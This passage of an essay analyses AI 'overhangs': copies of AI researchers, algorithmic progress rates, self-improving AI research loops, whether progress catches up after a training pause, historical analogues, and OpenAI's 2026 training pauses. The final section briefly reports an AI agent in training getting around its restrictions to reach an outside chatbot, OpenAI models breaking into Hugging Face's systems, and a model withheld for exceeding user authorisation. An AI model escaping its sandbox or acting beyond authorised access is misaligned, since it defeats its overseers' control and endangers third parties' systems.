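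Even with perfect cooperation, some work has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, 58,000 copies can finish it at most ten times faster than one copy. Adding more chips would not speed up those steps, though faster chips would. Research is limited further because experiments also need compute. In a 2027 scenario from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading developer spends only 5% to 10% of its compute on running its AI researchers and 35% on their experiments. With the same shares, the illustrative cluster would run about 3,000 to 6,000 researchers.

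The abundance of copies may make the change more gradual. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* points out that if developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of any model they can afford to train, AI systems could together contribute more to AI research than people do while each is still clearly worse than a human researcher. They would compensate by thinking for longer, dividing tasks into small parts and producing many candidate solutions. Much of the run-time overhang would then be in use before any single system matched a person. The paper notes that this depends on whether numbers and speed can make up for lower intelligence. If they can't, people will go on doing most of the research until a model is good enough, and then hundreds of thousands of competent copies could take over the work at once.

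## Algorithmic overhang: more capability from the same chips

If copies of an AI system took over AI research, they might find better algorithms and so get more capability from the chips they already run on. How much more depends on the size of the algorithmic overhang.

### Undiscovered methods and unused ones

This stock includes both undiscovered methods and known ones that are not yet in use. For example, a company might keep a discovery secret from its competitors, or make it just after starting a three-month training run.

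Known methods are easier to reason about than undiscovered ones because developers can test them on small models and estimate the gain. Developers also compete hard, so probably few good methods are unused at any one time. Undiscovered methods could be worth far more, but the evidence for them has to be indirect.

### The 20-watt brain

A common argument for large undiscovered gains starts from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. An Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts. Over 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. If 10,000 H100s drew 700 watts each for the 116 days they need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, they would use about 19.5 million kilowatt-hours, more than 5,000 times as much. People also learn a language from far fewer words than a language model reads. So there must be a way to learn that uses far less energy and data than current training does.

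This doesn't show that the same chips could do 5,000 times as much. The comparison is in watts, whereas an algorithmic overhang concerns what existing chips can do with a given number of operations. The brain saves energy partly because its cells work slowly and store information where they process it, and new software can't give a chip these physical properties. Estimates of how many operations a computer would need to match a brain differ by several orders of magnitude, so nobody knows how much of the gap software could close.

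The energy figure also leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain that a child starts with. And even if a far better algorithm exists, researchers might find it next year or next century, all at once or through many small improvements. The brain therefore offers some support for step 1 (a stock builds up) but almost none for step 2 (something releases it suddenly).

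### A modern chess program on an old computer

In chess, an algorithmic overhang can be measured in hindsight. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how small a computer could have done the same with a modern program. To imitate slower machines, Hippke limited the number of positions that the program Stockfish 8 could examine in each game. Stockfish 8 then played 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs.

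On 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, only when Hippke cut its speed to 68 million instructions a second, slightly less than the 70 million that an ordinary 1994 desktop with a 486 processor could manage. With the right program, a desktop could have matched Kasparov three years before the supercomputer beat him. Hippke estimated that the overhang, at its largest, was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in computation. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,000 on a typical 1997 computer, 150 points above Kasparov's, which corresponds to scoring about 70% against him.

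Hippke didn't limit the old machines to the memory they really had, which favoured them in the test. The gap between algorithms also narrowed on the slowest hardware, where no algorithm can do much. Leela Chess Zero, a program based on a neural network like today's AI models, coped less well with slow machines. It needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points, and a large network might not have fitted on an old computer.

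Chess is good evidence that a large overhang can go unnoticed for years, but weaker evidence that it can be released suddenly. A gain of 100 to 1,000 times over about two decades comes to between 26% and 41% a year, and programmers achieved it through many modest changes, such as better ways to evaluate a position. They also needed newer hardware, since they test a change by having the program play thousands of games, so probably nobody could have discovered the overhang on a 486 using only a 486.

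### How fast AI software improves

Researchers usually estimate the factor by which the compute needed to train a language model to a given capability falls each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, treats about 3x a year as the standard figure. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they don't all measure the same thing.

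Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit from more compute and *b* is the quality of the software. Models that share a training recipe should have the same *b*, so the differences between them reveal *k*. On average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

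This result is very sensitive to *k*, which the researchers could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implied 4x a year and another 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x. With the central estimate, if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual frontier's pace of 0.55.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. For each level, the author drew a trend line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute. The compute needed fell by 16x a year on the median line, and by 60x a year in an average of the levels weighted by the author's judgment.

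Unlike the first developer, a rival can copy known methods and train a small model on a large model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its larger teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first. Newer models also tend to reason for longer when they run, so the extra compute needed to run them may offset part of the saving in training.

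Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10x a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6x with data and model size held fixed.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3x |
| Ho and colleagues | Software behind the most capable models | 6x (range 1x to 50x) |
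| MIRI | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x (range 2x to 50x) |
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | About 1.6x |

All of these figures are rates of progress, while an overhang is a stock of possible gains not yet made. A high rate shows that developers find new methods and apply them quickly, which suggests that few known methods lie unused. It doesn't show how many methods are left to find.

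Much of the progress may come from better training data rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not that different. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience that better training data accounts for a large fraction of the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this at small scale by comparing data sets and model designs from 2019 with those of 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation, most progress from 2019 to 2024 was better data engineering. Good data takes time and money to collect and filter, so accumulated improvements in data are less likely than accumulated ideas to arrive all at once.

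### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements. Most of the improvements raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so together they gave only 7.9x, rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

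One change helped more as training runs grew. Around 2017, developers began to replace LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind current language models. To reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. The researchers estimated a 352-fold gain by extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023. Developers had also learned to divide compute better between larger models and more data, which added a factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the total gain since 2012, measured in orders of magnitude. In runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold in a decade, or about 35% a year.

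The extrapolation is long, since Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the runs of 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found such effects negligible in its data. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily.

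Still, other evidence suggests that some gains depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses models that use only part of their network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2x gain from this design, but two other studies estimated gains of 7x and 20x and found that the gain grows with scale. Forethought thinks gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, though nobody has measured this cleanly.

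The speed of algorithmic progress, and whether it depends on scale, matters for any rule that caps the size of training runs. If algorithms improve by 3x a year at every scale, developers who stay under the cap gain a factor of ten in effective compute in about two years, but at 1.6x a year the same gain takes nearly five. Methods that help only in large runs wouldn't help these developers until the cap ends.

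It is tempting to conclude that such gains cannot pile up during a cap. They can't pile up as capability, but they could pile up as knowledge. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a formula for an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose a cap holds *T* at 1 while researchers improve *A* from 1 to 10, and *T* rises to 10 when the cap ends. If the improvements in *A* help only at the larger scale, capability stays at 1 during the cap and then jumps to 100. If they help equally at every scale, capability is *A* × *T*, so it rises to 10 during the cap and to 100 afterwards. Gains that depend on scale therefore make a cap more effective while it lasts, but they can also make the jump in capability larger when it ends.

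This requires researchers to find the methods without large training runs, which is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm might make small models worse and still improve large ones, so researchers who test it only on small models could reject it. Cunningham and colleagues add that people have little reason to look for algorithms they can't yet use, and no way to test them. If a cap covers experiments as well as finished models, most of the discoveries will probably come after it ends.

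These discoveries could then come quickly. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. It gives the example of a discovery that is worth 3x now but might be worth 100x later, with more compute. Researchers would still have to make these discoveries after the cap, one experiment at a time, so step 3 would take longer than if they had a list of proven methods ready.

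### When AI improves its own software

AI systems that do AI research could release an algorithmic overhang without a lucky human insight. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that a limit on hardware would then no longer stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. The release doesn't require a discontinuity, because each improvement can be small as long as it makes the next one come sooner. Automated AI research is therefore the strongest route to a sudden release and the most serious reason to accept steps 2 and 3.

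Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is usually harder, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research effort as the one before.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, from twice as many researchers, so

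time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, for example 12 months, then 8.5, then 6. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, for example 12 months, then 16, then 22. Doublings get faster only if *r* is above 1, and Epoch AI reports that published estimates are very uncertain and lie on both sides of that value.

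In practice, people still do part of the work, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model raises total research effort. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The researchers estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so each has doubled when the other did. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

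They estimate that the actual figure has been at most about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and at that rate doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

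The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is fragile. If software improves by 10x a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort only triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be more than tripling each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each additional point is rising.

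The main objection to such a loop is that experiments need compute. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold while the chips stay the same, each researcher has at most a tenth as much compute for experiments. Clever researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how far this can make up for running fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from company data was inconclusive. The shortage of compute will be worse if most new methods show their value only in large runs.

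A small test suggests that AI agents doing research can also stop finding improvements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid for AI agents to try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress had almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human experts kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so better models or a different set-up could change them.

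Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. This is a possible way around the shortage of compute, similar to the "efficiency overhang" that a cap on training might release. A lack of training data could also slow the loop, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it wouldn't stop progress from accelerating.

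Even if the loop starts, it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which could cause a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts limit further progress. If two processes each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that process's compute use would only double overall efficiency. That is far smaller than the gains in the most alarming forecasts, and a larger spurt would require AI to improve the other process as well.

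## Whether AI progress would catch up after a pause

Suppose a government forbids larger training runs for three years and then lifts the ban. Chips and algorithms have improved in the meantime, so developers may try to make up three years of progress at once. Whether they succeed depends on steps 1 to 3 of the overhang argument: how large a stock builds up, how suddenly the limit ends, and how quickly developers turn the stock into capability.

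### Two models of progress after a pause

Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts in 2023, compared two simplified models. In one, AI capability follows an underlying curve that keeps rising during a pause, and developers return to it when the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves AI permanently three years behind where it would have been.

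Both are special cases of one formula. If capability normally rises by *g* points a year and a pause lasts *t* years, then

jump after the pause = *c* × *g* × *t*

where *c* is the share of the lost progress that developers recover. In the first model *c* is 1, and in the second it is 0. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts *g* at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024. At that rate, a three-year pause would end with a jump of 42 points if *c* is 1, 21 points if it is one half, and none if it is 0. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in the middle but didn't know where. The answer also matters to a laboratory that pauses alone. It regains its lead if *c* is 1, and loses three years to its competitors if *c* is 0.

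Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same compute. If it would have been nearly as good, compute matters most, and chips that pile up during a pause can make up for lost years. If it would have been much weaker, developers also need the methods and experience they gain along the way. The common estimate that algorithms improve 3x a year suggests it would have been much weaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so four years of improvement at that rate imply that the 2018 model would have been about as good as a 2022 model trained with an eightieth of GPT-4's compute. But this lowers *c* only for a pause that stops research, since researchers can keep improving their methods if a pause stops only large training runs.

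Stein-Perlman also asked whether a laboratory could quickly carry out a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 32 years. The largest known AI data centre today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. It could finish the run in about 77 days with the chips at top speed, or about 220 days at 35% of that speed. One site can therefore already hold enough hardware to complete a run a hundred times larger than 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year.

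A laboratory can catch up with one large training run only if someone has built the data centre before the limit ends. Epoch AI estimates that a site using a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. The run might also go worse than hoped. Stein-Perlman expected a 10²⁸ run to go better if the laboratory had done a 10²⁷ run a year earlier, though he couldn't say how much better.

AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models speed up research, earn revenue, attract investors and researchers, and produce useful data about how people use them. A pause weakens all of these effects, so Stein-Perlman thought a complete return to the old curve was even less realistic. Frightening new capabilities can lead companies or governments to slow down, but he judged that the feedback speeds up progress on balance.

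Part of this feedback would continue under a cap on large training runs, because developers could still use and sell their existing models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A cap would stop the models behind these agents from getting larger, but researchers could keep finding more work for the agents.

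### Where a factor of 32,768 comes from

A commenter on the essay that distinguished four claims about a pause estimated how large the jump would be after three years. The commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards in that time, each four times as good as the last at running AI models, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. The commenter also assumed that algorithms would improve at least as fast, adding another factor of 64, and that developers would be willing to double their spending on a single run each year, adding a factor of 8. Together, these factors multiply to 32,768.

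The hardware factor is far too high. Nvidia released its 3090 card in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three generations take about six years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over three years, that is a factor of 3.3, with a range of 2.5 to 4.6. Performance per dollar grew very little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Even three years at the faster pace would give only a factor of 8.

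These figures are based on the chips' theoretical top speed, but chips can improve faster at particular kinds of work. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. So the commenter's hardware factor is too high for both training and running models, but less so for running them.

The commenter's 4x for algorithms is more defensible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about 3x to 4x a year, although other estimates are much lower or higher. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls even faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But cheaper hardware accounts for part of that drop, so multiplying it by a separate hardware factor would count the same gain twice.

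The spending factor is low by past standards. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5x a year, or 43x over three years. It is unclear whether budgets would keep rising while the law forbids the training runs they are meant to fund. The table shows how much the answer to whether progress would catch up depends on such assumptions. All its cases are illustrative, and the last two are guesses about a pause that drives money and people away.

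| Case | Performance per dollar, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Spending per run, yearly | Product after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 4x | 4x | 2x | 32,768x |
| Recent rates continue | 1.5x | 3x | 3.5x | About 3,900x |
| Budgets stay flat | 1.5x | 4x | 1x | 216x |
| Demand falls | 1.25x | 2x | 1x | About 16x |
| Investors leave as well | 1.25x | 1.5x | 0.8x | About 3x |

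If recent rates continued, developers would also gain a factor of about 3,900 in three years without a pause. The figure therefore measures how far a pause could set them back, and they would produce a jump of that size only if they made up all the lost progress at once.

More fundamentally, the calculation wrongly counts better algorithms as unused during the pause. Under a cap on large runs, developers would use most new methods in the models they may still train, and only methods that depend on scale would go unused until the pause ended. If the pause stopped research instead, most of the improvement would never happen. Without the factor for algorithms, the 216x in the table falls to about 3.4x.

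### Whether chips would keep piling up

The essay's author replied to the commenter that almost every input to AI progress depends on demand from AI laboratories, and that Nvidia surely plans its production around expected demand. The commenter answered that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games, and that demand for running existing AI models would keep growing during a pause on training.

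Demand from gaming would do little to sustain chip production at today's scale, but demand for running AI models would do a lot. A cap on the largest training runs would directly remove little demand for chips, since final training runs probably use only about 5% of OpenAI's yearly compute, by the rough estimate given earlier. Stopping all AI research would remove far more, because research, training and internal use take at least 66% of Anthropic's compute budget. Even a cap on only the largest runs could reduce demand indirectly if customers and investors lost interest in models that no longer improved much.

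The total stock of AI chips can also keep growing after demand stops growing. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If sales had always grown at 2.5x a year, all the computing power ever sold would equal about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.5). Three more years of flat sales would raise the total to 4.1 years' worth, nearly four times as much. Over the same three years, the total would grow 2.4-fold if sales halved immediately and almost 16-fold if they kept growing at 2.5x a year. These calculations don't account for chips wearing out.

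Step 1 can therefore hold even if demand falls sharply, but the stock would be much smaller than 64-fold. At the recent pace of 5x a year, developers would ordinarily take about ten months to increase the compute in their largest runs fourfold.

The two also disagreed about what a chip shortage implies. The essay treated the 2023 shortage as strong evidence against a later jump, because manufacturers who are cautious in a boom would be even more cautious when their largest customers stop buying. The commenter replied that factories may be unable to grow faster, and that Nvidia, which had little competition, could raise its profits by selling fewer chips. If factories are the limit, customers now waiting would buy the chips that AI developers stopped buying during a pause, and production would hardly fall at first. The 2026 shortage fits this explanation better than it fits manufacturers'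 caution, because memory makers have sold their output years ahead. But developers would then have to take chips away from paying customers when the pause ended.

### How long a stock takes to use up

Let *S* be the factor by which developers could raise effective compute when the limit ends, and *f* the largest factor by which they can raise it in a year. Then

years to use up the stock = log(*S*) / log(*f*)

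Using up a 216x stock at 20x a year takes log(216)/log(20), or about 1.8 years. These numbers are also illustrative. The 20x rate is somewhat faster than the recent rate of 15x a year, which comes from 5x more training compute and 3x better algorithms.

| Stock | At 5x a year | At 20x a year | At 100x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16x | 1.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 216x | 3.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
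| 3,900x | 5.1 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 32,768x | 6.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.3 years |

The time needed to use up the stock grows with the logarithm of its size, so large errors in the stock change the time little. The commenter's stock is about 150 times as large as the 216x stock, but at 20x a year it takes only about twice as long to use up. To use up 216x in six months, developers would have to multiply effective compute by nearly 2.5 every month.

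Using up the stock is easier than returning to the old curve, because the curve keeps rising in the meantime. If it rises by a factor of *h* each year, the time to reach it is

log(*S*) / (log(*f*) − log(*h*))

A 216x stock after a three-year pause corresponds to a curve that rises 6x a year. If developers then advanced at 20x a year, they would use up the original stock in 1.8 years but need about 4.5 years to reach the curve, because it would keep rising. Progress could therefore be clearly faster than usual for several years without a discontinuity.

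Both formulas assume that developers scale up in stages. They fail if a finished data centre is waiting and developers can skip the intermediate models. A single training run could then use the whole hundredfold increase in compute within the months needed to prepare and complete it. Step 3 is most plausible in this scenario, which requires that construction of large data centres continues during the pause and that developers can get a very large run right without much practice.

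The construction of single sites limits the size of this stock. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Developers can link several sites for one run, but doing so adds technical difficulties.

### What exactly stops

"Pause" can mean several policies, and they leave different stocks behind.

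| What the pause stops | What happens to chips | What happens to algorithms | Likely stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | They accumulate nearly as fast as before | They improve, and developers use most gains in smaller models | Many chips, plus methods that help only in large runs |
| All AI research | They accumulate more slowly, mainly to run existing models | They hardly improve | A smaller number of chips |
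| Research and chip production | The existing chips age | They hardly improve | Little beyond the chips already there |

Another commenter on the essay argued that its case holds for a thorough pause on AI research, but that nobody is likely to agree to one. A realistic pause would cap only the largest models. Nearly all other research would continue because current models already make money, and chip progress is limited more by factories and expertise than by demand. The commenter estimated that such a cap would leave "90% of the problem with overhang".

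This is right about chips but probably wrong about the total, because developers would already be using most of the better algorithms when the cap ended. The remaining overhang would mainly be in training compute. The same commenter also warned that a cap gives newer companies time to learn what the leaders already know, so more of them would be ready to start large runs as soon as it ended.

Limits on chip factories address step 1 more directly. A third commenter pointed out that if a large factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time as quickly as with software. These limits would take years to have much effect because existing factories would keep producing chips.

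A ban on releasing new models, with no limit on training, would not create a training-compute overhang. Stein-Perlman noted that laboratories could still learn from their unreleased models how to build stronger ones. But society would have less chance to get used to new models, and the public could see several years of progress all at once when the ban ended.

### The search for historical examples

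In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for other technologies that had caught up after an interruption. Its summary answers the title's question with "No". He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend line. The graphs came from a database with 135 performance curves, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time, and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled to find discontinuities.

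Heninger counted a pause followed by growth as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the growth came from an input that had kept improving in the meantime, as chips might during a pause on AI. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The land speed record was the closest match to catch-up growth after a pause. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and the record did not improve much until 1963. It then rose extremely fast for two years. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it had also led to better engines, including the jet engine for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and the first jet-powered car took the record in 1963. But the record did not quite return to its 1920–1940 trend, and it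 soon stalled again. Heninger added that few people put much money into record-breaking cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car earlier and made the growth smoother.

Fibre-optic cables look more like an overhang on a graph, because their capacity grew steadily, paused, and then quickly returned to its trend. But the pause came from the technology itself. A new generation of cables had usually needed one major change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came later and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators went through similar slow and fast periods, as engineers exhausted one design and then found another. These cases are poor models of a legal pause, but they do resemble the release of an algorithmic overhang, in which progress is held up until someone finds a missing idea.

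The banned technologies offer little support for catch-up growth either. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while its industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after Prohibition, but he did find that people drank less after it than before. This is weak evidence that alcohol had not suddenly become much cheaper, because taxes, habits and the Great Depression also affected how much people drank.

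The pause in recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, was short. The US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments in 1974 because of possible biological hazards. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar in 1975. Scientists later relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

Nuclear power became cheaper in the 1960s, and then its construction costs rose sharply as safety rules multiplied. Heninger observed that even nuclear power's supporters expect lighter regulation to cut costs only about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, and not to where the trend of the 1960s would have taken them by now. A commenter thought this case does show an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built, but doubted that the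 industry could catch up completely, since it never trained the workers or built the factories it would have had without the rules. If the commenter is right, nuclear power has a large stock of unused designs and no quick way to use them, so step 1 holds but step 3 fails.

Another reader suggested warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the building of large warships until the end of 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The reader calculated that the US carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. Heninger examined total naval tonnage and found possible signs of catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers, and he came to distrust the data. The war also explains why the United States built so many ships.

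Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap back to its old trend, if the ban ended at all. The most relevant evidence comes from technologies that were interrupted from outside while an important input kept improving, and his examples include only a handful of these. Suppose there were five and none caught up fully. If the chance of a full catch-up were 45%, that would still happen about one time in twenty. His search shows that catch-up growth isn't normal for technologies in general, but a handful of cases is too few to show that it's unlikely under the conditions that matter for AI.

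A commenter at AI Impacts raised the most important objection, which is that many technologies may lack an overhang because research on the technology itself limits their progress. For AI, the bottleneck may instead be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses work on the most advanced models.

Heninger had anticipated part of this. Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a halt in record attempts did not slow engine makers. AI companies, by contrast, are among the largest buyers of the chips they depend on, so a pause could slow chip progress. The objection is therefore strongest against a cap that lets companies run and sell existing models. Their chip purchases would fund better chips during the cap, much as military and airline purchases funded the jet engines that record-breaking cars later used.

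### How limits end

Step 2 holds only if the limit ends suddenly. Stein-Perlman listed several ways this could happen. A law might expire without renewal, a condition for lifting it might be met, or a court might strike it down. A government might also repeal it because attitudes changed or because a foreign advance alarmed the public, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957. He considered a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

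Heninger thought this unlikely because governments find it easier to pass rules than to repeal them. The people who won the ban would still be around when it was due to end, and the industry that opposed it would probably have less money and influence by then. The ban would also reduce the excitement that new technologies depend on. Investors might return quickly, but researchers who had left and students who had chosen other careers would not. A commenter on the earlier essay doubted that a short pause would keep people out of the field, and guessed that they would avoid it only if they expected the pause to last more than about five years.

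The record on repeal is mixed. Heninger cited a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of closely decided policies in US state referendums, which found that about 40% were still in force a century later. That is a high proportion, but most had gone by then, usually within a few decades. Heninger's argument about influence is also weaker for AI, because under a cap on large training runs, AI companies would still earn money from their existing models and could use it to campaign against the cap.

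Even if a pause is never repealed, developers could evade it and use the accumulated chips. As chips accumulate, more people can afford a training run above the limit, and monitoring becomes harder unless inspectors improve too. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, the hardware cost of a run of fixed size falls to less than a third of its original level in three years. A secret run would also give safety institutions less warning than a repeal, which usually follows a public debate.

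Officials can avoid ending a pause suddenly by raising the limit on training runs in stages. If the largest permitted run grew tenfold each year, developers would need two years to reach a run a hundred times larger, even if they already had the chips for it. Stein-Perlman preferred a limit that rises this way, or audits of training runs, to a limit that disappears all at once. If officials keep to the schedule and can enforce it, step 2 fails even though step 1 still holds.

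### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on its latest models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and early tests suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability.

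The pause was partial. According to tbreak, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it completed smaller-scale training and evaluations. Researchers could keep learning, and chip production was unaffected.

A second pause followed in September, after an AI agent in training got around its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI noticed the problem on 20 September and restarted training on 1 October. The models now train with stored copies of web pages. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI had AI agents attack its training environments, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave limited internet access.

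As in the recombinant DNA case, the temporary halt ended with tighter rules than before. The restart also shows that a company can stop and resume quickly when it keeps its staff, chips and data centres. A company might not keep them through a national ban that lasted for years.

OpenAI stayed near the front of the field. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model did not keep closely enough to what users had authorised, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top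 of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

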